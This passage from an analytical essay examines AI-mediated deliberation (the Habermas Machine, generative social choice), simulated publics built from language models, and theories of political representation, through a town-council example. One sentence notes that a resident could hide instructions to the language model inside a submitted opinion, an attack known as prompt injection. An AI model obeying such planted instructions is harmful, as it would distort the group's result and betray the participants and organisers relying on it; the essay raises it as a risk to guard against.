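The revised statements leaned towards the minority, but people more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, and the researchers conclude that the content of the statements persuaded people. That may be right, but conformity could also explain some of the movement. A member who reads a statement that leans against her view learns that she is probably outnumbered, and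 she may conform even though nobody is watching her.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Endorsement of the statements was similarly high, and agreement rose again. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

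These shifts are harder to interpret than those in a deliberative poll, because the assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage. The machine could also have nudged every group in the same direction. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of its statements and the direction groups moved, but their estimate was positive, so the test does not rule out a modest effect.

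### A slate with a guarantee

Voting theory relies on proofs, but nobody can prove much about what a language model will write. This makes it difficult to use language models in elections. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore first assume that a model answers two kinds of query perfectly, and prove what a procedure could guarantee under that assumption. They then test how close real models come to perfect answers.

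In a discriminative query, the model predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a set of people and a number r, and has to write the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. The statement only has to delight one person if r is 1, but if r is the size of the whole set, the model has to maximize the lowest rating, which tends to produce a lowest common denominator.

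To build a slate of k statements for n people, the procedure searches for a statement that n/k people would rate as highly as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets aside the n/k people who like it most, and repeats this with those who remain. For the town's 100 residents and a slate of four, each statement has to represent 25 people. Suppose residents give 4 points to a statement that exactly matches their view, supporters of a closure and of an open street would both give 3 points to the school-run plan, and no other statement does better with both groups.

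| Round | Residents remaining | Statement added | People it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 closure, 35 open, 25 toll | Close the street | 25 closure supporters |
| 2 | 15 closure, 35 open, 25 toll | Leave the street open | 25 open-street supporters |
| 3 | 15 closure, 10 open, 25 toll | Charge drivers a toll | 25 toll supporters |
| 4 | 15 closure, 10 open | Close it for the school run only | 15 closure and 10 open-street supporters |

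Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Under it, each statement represents an equal share of the people, and no group has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if it contains at least n/k people, all its members would give the same other statement at least a certain rating, and each is matched to a statement they rate below that. In the town, the last 15 closure supporters would rather be matched to "Close the street", but they are fewer than 25, so they have no valid complaint.

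The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A group has no valid complaint if even one member is well represented, so a slate could meet the guarantee while suiting one toll supporter and disappointing the other 24. The procedure usually does better because it matches each statement to the people who like it most.

Representation also depends on how many people's opinions the model can take into account at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if a generative query can cover only slightly fewer than n/k people, no procedure can guarantee representation in every case. For the town and a slate of four, the limit is 18 residents. The proof uses an artificial population in which every small set of people has a statement that appeals only to its members. Such statements can crowd out more widely popular ones.

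Real opinions are probably more orderly. If they vary along a few dimensions, such as religious to secular and economic left to right, then random samples are very likely to be enough. The required sample size depends on the complexity of people's opinions and the length of the slate, but not on the size of the population, so in principle the method could serve a whole country.

### Testing the slates

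An earlier version of *Generative Social Choice* reports an OpenAI-funded pilot from November 2023. A hundred US residents wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and the procedure turned their answers into five statements. Another hundred residents rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the hundred raters, 75 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 "mostly". Nobody rated another statement above their own.

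The figure of 93 out of 100 is impressive, but the topic may have made it easier to reach. Four of the five statements were requests for privacy and for users' control over their data, so the slate did not have to represent sharply opposed camps.

A second pilot, in August 2024, covered abortion, a harder subject. Three of the five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. On a seven-point scale, 84 of 100 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels. Only one person chose a level below "well", the midpoint.

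This time the researchers also gave all the answers to GPT-4o and asked it for five statements. That slate reached the top two levels with 78 people, so the procedure's advantage was small. A check for possible complaints also slightly favoured the procedure. The largest group that would have preferred one of GPT-4o's statements to the procedure's slate, in the sense of the guarantee, had five members, while the largest group with the opposite preference had nine. A valid complaint needed 20, so this test found none against either slate. The stronger reason to use the procedure is that the council could explain to residents which rule produced the slate.

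GPT-4o answered the discriminative queries fairly well. Its predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The generative queries are harder to check. In one test, a generated statement beat the statements by all four members of a small group 61% of the time, judged by the lowest rating that the model predicted any member would give. The test therefore depended on the same model that had written the statements.

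In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the theory to models that make mistakes. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow, so a group may need more members, or a larger improvement in its ratings, before its complaint counts. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, and give each person an equal share of it. If the town's slate is limited to 100 words, the 40 closure supporters can claim 40 of them, the open-street supporters 35 and the toll supporters 25.

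The length limit helps a slate reflect how many people hold each view. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate that gives each view one short statement includes everybody but makes the group look evenly divided. Under the new rule, the larger side gets nine-tenths of the space. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis consultation about improving a city, the researchers' program did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. The people who wrote the reviews never saw the slates, so these results also rest on predicted ratings.

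### What the town's council would receive

From the same 100 residents, the Habermas Machine might return the school-run plan as the group's statement, while generative social choice would return the slate of four statements in the table. A council that needs a proposal to put to a vote should prefer the single statement, because it can act on it. The slate is better for a council that wants to know what residents think. The council can learn from it who is likely to object to the plan and what they want instead, but still has to choose what to do.

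Group size also separates the two targets. As a group grows, a single statement has to satisfy more people, and the easiest way to do that is to be vague. When Fish and colleagues asked a model to write for a large group, the results tended to be "milquetoast". The 2026 assessment of the Habermas Machine warns that using it on large groups could produce short, bland statements. The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of about five, so they cannot show how it would perform with a hundred people.

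Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages to reach larger populations. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine those results. Residents could inspect every stage, so the process would be easier to check than a single summary of a thousand opinions.

However, the view of a minority spread across the tables could disappear at the first stage. If the town's 100 residents sat at 20 tables of five at random, toll supporters would form a majority at only about two tables, although they are a quarter of the town. If the other tables' statements leave out the toll, the later stages have little to recover it from. A slate avoids this problem because it is built by looking for like-minded people across the whole population.

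### Agreement without argument

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's designers misunderstood Habermas. They cite him for the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Palomo Hernández replies that, for Habermas, people in a discussion must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but they need not reach it. Habermas even calls consensus "unattainable". But the machine always produces a group statement, so its users cannot finish by recognising that their positions are irreconcilable.

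His second objection is that the participants never argue with each other. Each of them works alone, writing two short texts and evaluating two sets of statements, and the machine does everything else, so nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. He also complains that the designers controlled the agenda, because they had a language model generate the questions from their examples and then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He accepts, though, that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

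He criticizes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, saying it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. That criticism better fits a 2022 predecessor, which could select statements that way. The 2024 version counts rankings instead, partly because adding up strengths of preference would reward people who exaggerate.

Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine CACM. The experiments measured endorsement and agreement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with. Sætra thinks democratic discussion depends heavily on friction between people, because it shows them what others care about. He also worries that participants who believe a machine is neutral will examine its statements less critically.

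The developers' 2026 assessment answers the first objection by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it deeply. A machine could therefore report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and leave the disagreement for a vote. Its statements are proposals, which participants can criticise and reject.

The machine in the experiments did not work this way, although such a machine could. Its developers trained it to win endorsement, and each discussion ended with a choice between two group statements. Members could give both a low rating, but they could not decide that the group had no common statement. This looks fairly simple to fix. The system could include candidates such as "We agree that children must be safe on the way to school, but not on whether drivers should pay". Supporters of all three options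 might well endorse that as a fair account of their dispute.

The developers concede more on the second objection. They accept that private exchanges with a machine may not build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and that resolving a conflict may depend on these. But they also see an advantage in privacy, because people may speak more honestly when nobody can judge them. In their surveys, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, many reported learning about other views, and almost none felt unwanted pressure. The developers think further experiments are needed to find out whether a good and lasting proposal requires personal contact.

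Palomo Hernández seems to have the stronger argument in this second dispute. If Manin is right that people form their preferences partly by hearing opposing arguments, it matters that a resident can question the person making the argument. With the machine, a driver might read that ambulances need the street, but could not ask the nurse how often they use it or whether another route would do. That loss may be acceptable for a quick draft, but it makes the machine a poor way to settle a quarrel between neighbours. The council could reduce the loss by using the machine's statement to open a public meeting, with a human chair who is free to edit the statement.

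The first objection doesn't apply to a slate, because a slate doesn't need agreement, but the second applies more strongly. In both pilots, participants answered a survey but wrote no critiques, and a different group rated the slate. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose letting participants vote on statements by other participants as well as on the slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a valid complaint.

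### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly tested related ideas instead of repeating the 2024 experiments. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) put an AI facilitator into live chats in which three people decided how to divide money between charities. Participants could talk to each other, which meets part of Palomo Hernández's objection. But they felt about equally well heard with and without the facilitator (averages of 4.4 and 4.5) and were equally satisfied. The ratings were already high without AI, which left little room for improvement.

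People may also object to AI mediation before they have tried it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a study of how information about AI-run deliberation affects people's willingness to take part. Some groups were much less willing to accept AI in this role. If those people stay away, a statement that everyone present endorses will still leave them out. Participants in the study did not see any AI output, so good experiences might change their minds.

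Faster drafting also does not remove the main burden on participants. Low and colleagues point out that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so human attention limits its size. Moats and Ganguly (2025) raise broader concerns about this work in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, which reviews the ten projects in the OpenAI programme that funded the chatbot pilot. They criticise assumptions that the projects shared but rarely stated, and encourage forms of participation from outside the technology industry.

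The largest gap concerns real decisions. Participants in the British experiments had no reason to lie, because nothing depended on the result. The 2026 assessment acknowledges that the machine assumes opinions are sincere, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. In the town, a café owner who would accept the school-run plan could write that only a full closure is tolerable, hoping to pull the draft toward closure. A resident could also hide instructions to the language model inside an opinion, an attack known as prompt injection. Residents would have a stronger reason to try either if the council promised in advance to adopt the resulting statement.

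## Simulated publics

The Habermas Machine predicts how people who have just written an opinion will rank a statement, and those people can then overrule its prediction by voting. In a simulated public, a language model supplies all the answers. The town's council could have a model answer its question 100 times, each time as a different resident, and tally the results without contacting anyone. Researchers call such a set of answers a silicon sample.

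### How a model answers as a population

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. Researchers describe someone, say a 58-year-old Catholic woman with a degree and an average income, and instruct the model to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this with many profiles, in roughly the proportions found in the population, and add up the answers. The profiles can come from a census, so the people they describe may never have answered a question about politics.

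Most early research on simulated publics used generic characters, which Toubia (2025) contrasts with digital twins of real people. The prompt for a twin usually contains the person's answers to earlier questions. Survey organisations have these answers because they question the same panel of people repeatedly.

Other models start from an interview, as in the study by Park and colleagues described earlier. In an interview, people can give their reasons, which a model may be able to apply to a proposal that no survey has covered. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on people's answers instead of putting them in the prompt.

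Whichever method they use, researchers must decide how to turn predictions into answers. Suppose a model gives each simulated cyclist a 60% chance of supporting a road closure and each simulated driver a 40% chance. Averaging these chances produces a gap of 20 points between the groups. If each simulated person instead gives the more likely answer, the same predictions produce a gap of 100 points, because every cyclist supports the closure and no driver does.

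### An early success

Argyle and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, short descriptions of thousands of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each person had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that 90% of the predictions were correct. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail, but this figure favours the simulation. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between the simulated and real answers.

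These results were striking for a model of that age, but the votes were fairly easy to predict. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a simple rule based on party would also have done well. The votes also dated from 2012 to 2020, and the news and encyclopedias in the model's training data may have included the election results. Verasight objects that a test on past events cannot separate skill from memory.

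*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports another favourable result with the same weakness. Its simulated vote for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, made with versions of GPT-4o, was about as accurate as late polls from three agencies. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the training data may have included the election result. The researchers separately measured the models' existing knowledge of the result.

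### A correct total and a wrong minority

Suppose 90 of the town's residents can walk to the pharmacy and 10 use wheelchairs. The council proposes a plan that would remove the nearest parking. The plan has the support of 54 residents in the larger group (60%) and only 2 in the smaller one (20%), for a total of 56. A simulation predicts 51 supporters in the larger group and 5 in the smaller one. Its total is correct, but it overstates support among the wheelchair users by 30 points.

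The error in the total is the average of the errors in the groups, weighted by their size:

0.9 × (−3⅓) + 0.1 × 30 = 0

If a simulation misjudges the views of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the resulting error in the total is only a tenth as large, and a small opposite error about everyone else can cancel it. A council that checked only the total would trust the simulation and wrongly conclude, for example, that wheelchair users were evenly divided.

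Errors cancelled in this way in a test of a digital-twin system called THESEUS. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the system missed the real figures by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. The overall error can be smaller than all three only if the groups' errors partly offset one another. The system pulled every group towards an even split, which makes one party's supporters look too favourable and the other's too hostile on a question that divides the parties. Morris and Leff (2026), in Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, likewise describe simulated totals that were within four points of the real ones but resulted from many errors within subgroups.

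Simulating more people does little to reduce error. Raising the number from 500 to 5,000 cut THESEUS's error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The same increase in a random sample of real people would cut the usual margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. Simulated people share the model's mistakes, much as the residents who relied on one traffic forecast shared its errors.

Repeating a simulation does not show that it is accurate either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers repeated in three weekly waves. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing one another, but were less good at reproducing the human answers.

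### Tests against real surveys

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published a test of whether a language model could stand in for members of its survey panel. Pew gave the model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, and had it complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these simulated members, or "twins", estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

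*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Twins that always gave the most likely answer would show both faults, as the cyclists and drivers did, but so would a model that relied on stereotypes. Pew is not neutral, since it holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, but it had real answers to compare with the twins'.

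In November, Wang and colleagues found mostly the opposite, that their models made groups look too alike. They had 14 models predict how 1,000 members of Pew's panel answered questions about economic inequality, given eight earlier answers from each member. Eleven of the models also predicted answers to a survey on national identity. For these eleven, between 22% and 51% of the predicted answers would have had to move to a different option to match the real overall results. The figure was about 2% for an ordinary statistical model with the same information, though that model had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same questions.

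The Pew data contained 1,281 clear differences between groups. When the prompt included the person's demographic profile, the typical language model reproduced 41.8% of these differences and the best about 60%, while the statistical model reproduced 82%. Black respondents, for instance, were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say this.

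The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes, which simulated publics are usually meant to capture. The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes. Circumstances follow fairly closely from income, age and education, while people with the same profile can hold very different opinions.

To find out where the simulated differences came from, Wang and colleagues paired each person's earlier answers with somebody else's profile. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The typical model's predictions showed a gap of 51 points when sorted by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when sorted by people's real incomes. The twins' answers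 depended largely on the profile they were given and little on what the person had said. This fits the conclusion in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they copy.

The result also undermines a common way of validating simulated samples, which is to check that they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can reproduce many of those differences from group labels alone.

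*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were given demographic prompts and answered questions about health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. For particular groups, they were less accurate than a rule that gave every group the survey's average answer.

That rule is very crude. In the pharmacy example, it would assign 56% support to both groups and miss the wheelchair users by 36 points. Its one advantage is that the average comes from real people. A model that got every difference between groups right could still be less accurate than the rule if its estimates were ten points too high for every group. But Ratto's models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so an error in the overall level cannot be the whole explanation.

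The models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. On some questions they erased differences between groups' reported access to services, which a council would need to know about when changing the parking near a pharmacy.

Ratto's results help explain why Pew and Wang and colleagues disagree. The models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups depending on the topic, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so no single adjustment could correct these errors.

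### The 2026 midterm elections

The American elections of November 2026 offered a cleaner test, because the results could not have been in any model's training data. Verasight fixed its forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote. It drew 1,000 profiles for each state, matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification, and obtained voting probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

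The simulation's root-mean-square error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives large misses extra weight. The simulation predicted 9 of the 14 winners correctly, and the polls predicted 10. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size, and it was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

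This result suited Verasight's business. The company also advertises that final national polls using its data came within about two points of the House popular vote, while the polling averages missed by more than four. But its own figures show that the simulation did only modestly worse than the polls. Both methods leaned towards the Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. Without those leans, the errors would have been about 6.0 points (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 points (√(6.4² − 3.8²)), and 14 races are too few to conclude much from a gap of that size. However, the simulation relied on past election results and Pew's surveys, so it still needed data from real people.

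The polls were also a weak benchmark that year. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that they predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) found that five pollsters' average errors in the six closest Senate races ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points. These were final polls, so their errors are not directly comparable with those of forecasts made five weeks earlier.

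Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), researchers in Amsterdam and Oxford, simulated the House elections in *Polling Without People* and erred in the other direction. They gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then led each one through the steps of deciding whether to vote and for whom. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The polls understated the Democrats, so the simulation's true error was probably smaller than ten points. Before the election, nobody could have known that the other simulation needed correcting towards the Democrats and this one, most likely, towards the Republicans.

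Elections are arguably the easiest case, because pollsters ask about them constantly. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. It missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, which would include local ones such as whether a town should close its main street.

### Adding predictions to real answers

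Simulations have done better when they extended what people had said instead of replacing it. Augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would give each citizen a software agent that helps them take part in more decisions than they have time for. In the 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tests a first step towards this with the Brazilian volunteers described earlier. The experiments were first published in 2024 and used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5.

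The data consist of 8,719 choices by 267 volunteers between pairs of 67 policy proposals. The researchers scored each proposal much as a Borda count would, then tested how well a small sample of volunteers could recover the scores from all 267. Scores from a 5% sample, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full scores. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the sample's choices and used them to predict the choices of another fifth of the remaining volunteers from their demographics. With these predictions added, the scores explained about 75% of the variation.

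This is probably because the small sample was so noisy. At the average rate, 13 people make about 425 choices, so each proposal appears in only about 13 pairings, and luck strongly affects its score. The benefit shrank as the sample grew. It was 7 to 10 points with a quarter of the volunteers, and the thesis describes the method as effective for samples below about 30%.

The best model predicted individual choices correctly 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually beat a rule that matched left-wing people with all of Lula's proposals and right-wing people with all of Bolsonaro's, so their predictions reflected more than party loyalty.

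These results come from one group of volunteers on a website, who were not representative of Brazil's population. The models predicted liberals and graduates more accurately than conservatives, centrists and people without a degree. In some cases, a model picked the same proposal less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. The test of collective preferences compared the models only with the unaided sample. An ordinary statistical model might have produced a similar gain, although the one that did well for Wang and colleagues was trained on hundreds of real answers.

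The thesis also builds twins of Swiss political parties. A model simulates each lawmaker using a record of speeches, documents and votes from 2003 to 2023, and the simulated members of a party then deliberate to produce a common statement. On twelve proposals put to popular votes, these statements often covered more of the party's internal viewpoints than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. Most residents of a town leave no public record comparable to the long ones lawmakers leave.

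The digital representatives of Jarrett and colleagues also worked from real opinions. In their hardest test, the researchers replaced every participant's critique of the draft statement with one from a model. Predicted agreement with the final statement was clearly lower when the models were not fine-tuned, but fell little or not at all when they were. The people and questions in the test's 330 discussions were absent from the training data, so the models had not simply memorised them.

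But the models only had to predict how people who had already stated an opinion would react to a draft, which is much easier than inferring a position from age and income. Jarrett and colleagues also intend the method for trying out decision procedures before people use them. They say they are not proposing substitutes for human accountability, and that any procedure improved this way still needs testing with real people.

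### Interviews and synthetic focus groups

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used interviews to build a teaching tool. An AI interviewer spoke with 90 Americans about their lives and about two policies, a higher minimum wage and priority for domestic job applicants. Agora's users draft a policy, and a model uses each transcript to predict how much that person would support it. Users can then listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views, revise the draft and see how the predictions change.

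The predictions matched the interviewees' own votes 82% of the time, but the interviewer had asked them about the same two policies, so the model was partly repeating what they had just said. The researchers did not check the predictions for the revised drafts, which users spend most of their time on.

In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the interviewees reported taking other people's perspectives more than those who saw only the predicted support did. Their policies also acknowledged more viewpoints. A student can benefit from this exercise even if some predictions are wrong, because the voices and reasons come from real people.

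In a synthetic focus group, simulated people discuss a question. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 of these discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. They invented a life story for each person, and an agent interviewed that person and then spoke for them. The discussions produced some imaginative ideas, such as protecting agents that report harmful behaviour by other agents. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the result. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget.

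Anthis and colleagues also cite evidence that agents with assigned political positions drift towards the model's leanings as a debate goes on. So a council that simulated a debate between drivers and cyclists would learn little about how much real drivers and cyclists disagree, though it might hear arguments it had missed.

Real participants in the same research generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. They were evenly split on whether they would prefer agents to a discussion with other people, and four in five were at least moderately worried about manipulation. The agents had just interviewed them, which is a much better basis for representing someone than a demographic profile. Still, the study recorded whether people felt well represented, and did not compare the agents' positions with an independent measure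 of the participants' views.

### What a council could use a simulation for

A council could reasonably use simulated residents to rehearse a consultation. The rehearsal might show that a question is ambiguous or that an obvious option is missing, and a false alarm would do little harm. Officials could also practise drafting plans with a tool like Agora before meeting the public.

The council could also use a model to extend a small sample, if it tests the model's predictions first. If 30 residents have answered, the council could hide 10 of their answers, have the model predict them from the other 20, and compare the predictions with the real answers. Wang and colleagues recommend running such tests on questions that people have already answered, separately for each estimate and each group that the final report will mention. A test with only 10 hidden answers would reveal large errors but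 could not show that the predictions are accurate for any particular group. The council would need more real answers to show that, and having them might reduce its need for the model.

Twins also create a privacy risk. In the Pew data, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of respondents and eight earlier answers singled out 18%, but all twelve together singled out 90%. In a town of 100, anyone who saw a twin's prompt could probably name the resident.

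The evidence does not support replacing a poll with a simulated public, especially on a new local question or to find out what a minority thinks. Even a perfectly accurate simulation might have no authority to speak for the town. The council should ask the wheelchair users what they think of the parking plan, which is practical because there are only ten of them.

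## Authority to represent

Suppose an AI could predict every resident's vote without error, and the whole town knew this because the system had been right about everyone in every ballot for years. The council now has to choose between closing the street for the school run and leaving it open. The system forecasts 58 votes to 42 for the closure and lists how each resident would vote. May it announce that the town has decided, so that nobody needs to vote?

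The ballot would produce the same numbers as the forecast, but a vote adopts a plan as well as reporting preferences. The 58 residents who are going to adopt the plan have not done so yet. Similarly, a bank may be certain that Ana will accept a loan, but she owes it nothing until she signs. Rousseau, who denied that anyone can represent a will, would have rejected the forecast for this reason, however accurate it was.

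Someone can also have the authority to decide for a population without accurately representing its opinion. A mayor with the legal power to close streets may close one against the wishes of most residents, and her decision is still binding. A newspaper with a perfectly accurate poll of those residents has no power to close the street.

Someone who values voting only because it tends to give people the policies they prefer will think the ballot pointless, since the predictor supplies the same policy at less cost. They are partly right, because a council with the power to decide about streets can let the forecast persuade it, as a good poll might. But the council would then have to announce that it had made the decision itself, since it would be false to say that the town had voted. Residents who disliked the result would then know whom to vote out.

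The residents could also vote to let forecasts count as ballots for a trial year. That vote would give the system authority to announce results, and another vote could end that authority. A forecast that the residents would have agreed to the trial cannot replace the vote, because it is itself only a forecast. For Bachmann and colleagues, too, the first decision that needs collective input is whether to use an AI system at all in a given setting, ahead of any choice about data or training.

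Researchers who study digital representatives often use "representation" to mean accuracy alone. The perfect predictor would get a perfect score on the measure that Jarrett and colleagues propose, which is based only on outcomes. An identical model that the council had built in secret from residents' browsing histories would get the same score, because the measure doesn't include consent.

### Pitkin's senses of representation

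The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that people use the word "representation" in several senses, most with their own standard of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* lists four of these senses. Because the formal sense has two parts, authorisation and accountability, there are five things to look for in an AI speaker.

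Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position, such as an election or an appointment. The predictor has no authorisation until somebody entitled to grant it does so, even if its accuracy improves from 90% to 100%. For Pitkin, accountability is mainly constituents' power to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. Whether anyone could hold an AI accountable in this way is disputed.

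The predictor does best at representing residents by resemblance, because its list of votes matches theirs, which no councillor's could. But this kind of representation, called descriptive representation, also covers shared interests and experience, and the predictor has no experience of things residents go through, such as waiting on the street for an ambulance.

A representative can also be a symbol, like a flag or a monarch, judged by whether the people it represents accept it. An AI could meet this standard, perhaps because it has a friendly voice and a local accent. But people can accept a symbol without giving it authority to make decisions, so this kind of acceptance would not justify an AI announcing a decision for them.

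The remaining sense is acting for people, which Pitkin calls substantive representation, and the standard is whether the representative's actions serve their interests. Theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows constituents' expressed wishes, or a trustee, who follows their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The predictor is an ideal delegate but cannot act as a trustee. If a landslip blocked the only other road on the morning of the closure, a good representative would keep the street open and explain why afterwards. A system that only forecasts votes would need a new forecast, and one that overrode the forecast for the residents' own good would face the objections to extrapolated volition.

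Pitkin wanted to keep both demands. A representative should promote people's interests while treating them as "capable of action and judgment", and should act in a way they do not object to. The predictor satisfies the residents' wishes but needs them only as a source of data, since the process doesn't require them to do anything. This probably best explains why the thought experiment makes people uneasy even when the forecast favors them.

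Two residents who disagree about whether the system "represents" them may therefore both be right. One may say it does because its output matches what people think, while the other says it doesn't because nobody chose it.

### Claims, audiences and speakers nobody elected

Charities, celebrities and campaigners speak for groups that never voted for them, and most AI speakers are more like them than like a member of parliament. The political theorist Michael Saward describes representation as a claim with five parts: a maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent, before an audience. In the town, the council (the maker) might put forward an AI (the subject) as the voice of a community that wants calmer streets (the object). The referent is the 100 actual residents, and the audience might be the regional government that pays for road works.

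Separating the object from the referent shows that "a community that wants calmer streets" is a description of the residents that they may reject. For Saward, representation begins when an audience accepts the claim, but the regional government could accept it before any resident had heard of it. Acceptance by the people described ought to count for more than acceptance by the people paying, but an account based only on a claim and an audience does not include this distinction.

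Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, sets out a further difficulty. If unelected representatives create their own constituency, neither prior authorisation nor later accountability constrains them. And if representatives shape people's preferences, those preferences are no longer an independent standard for judging the representatives. For example, residents told for a year that the town wants calmer streets may come to agree, but their agreement would be poor evidence that the claim was true at the start.

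In her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners receive them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people often reinforce the disadvantage they describe. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. A group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books left less room for theirs, and she agreed.

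Alcoff proposed that people who want to speak for others examine their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, accept responsibility for their words, and look at how those words affect the people concerned. She rejected the idea that people should speak only for themselves, because that would abandon those who cannot safely speak and because nobody's words affect only themselves.

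A language model also has a position in roughly Alcoff's sense. That position comes from the people who wrote most of its training text and from the company that tuned it, but the model's fluent, even tone hides this. Suppose the model reports that wheelchair users can accept the parking plan. Officials may find the report more persuasive than an angry letter from one of the ten residents who use wheelchairs, and may stop looking for such letters. On Alcoff's test of effects, the report would be objectionable even if accurate, because the ten residents could have spoken for themselves.

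In the philosopher Wendy Salkin's 2024 account, an informal representative is a party whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for a group, although no election or other systematic procedure selected that party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four ways an audience may do this: attributing the party's statements to the group, treating the party as a credible source on what the group values, relying on its testimony about what members want, or inviting it to stand in for them. A party can therefore become a representative without intending to, and may not know it has the role or may know and not want it.

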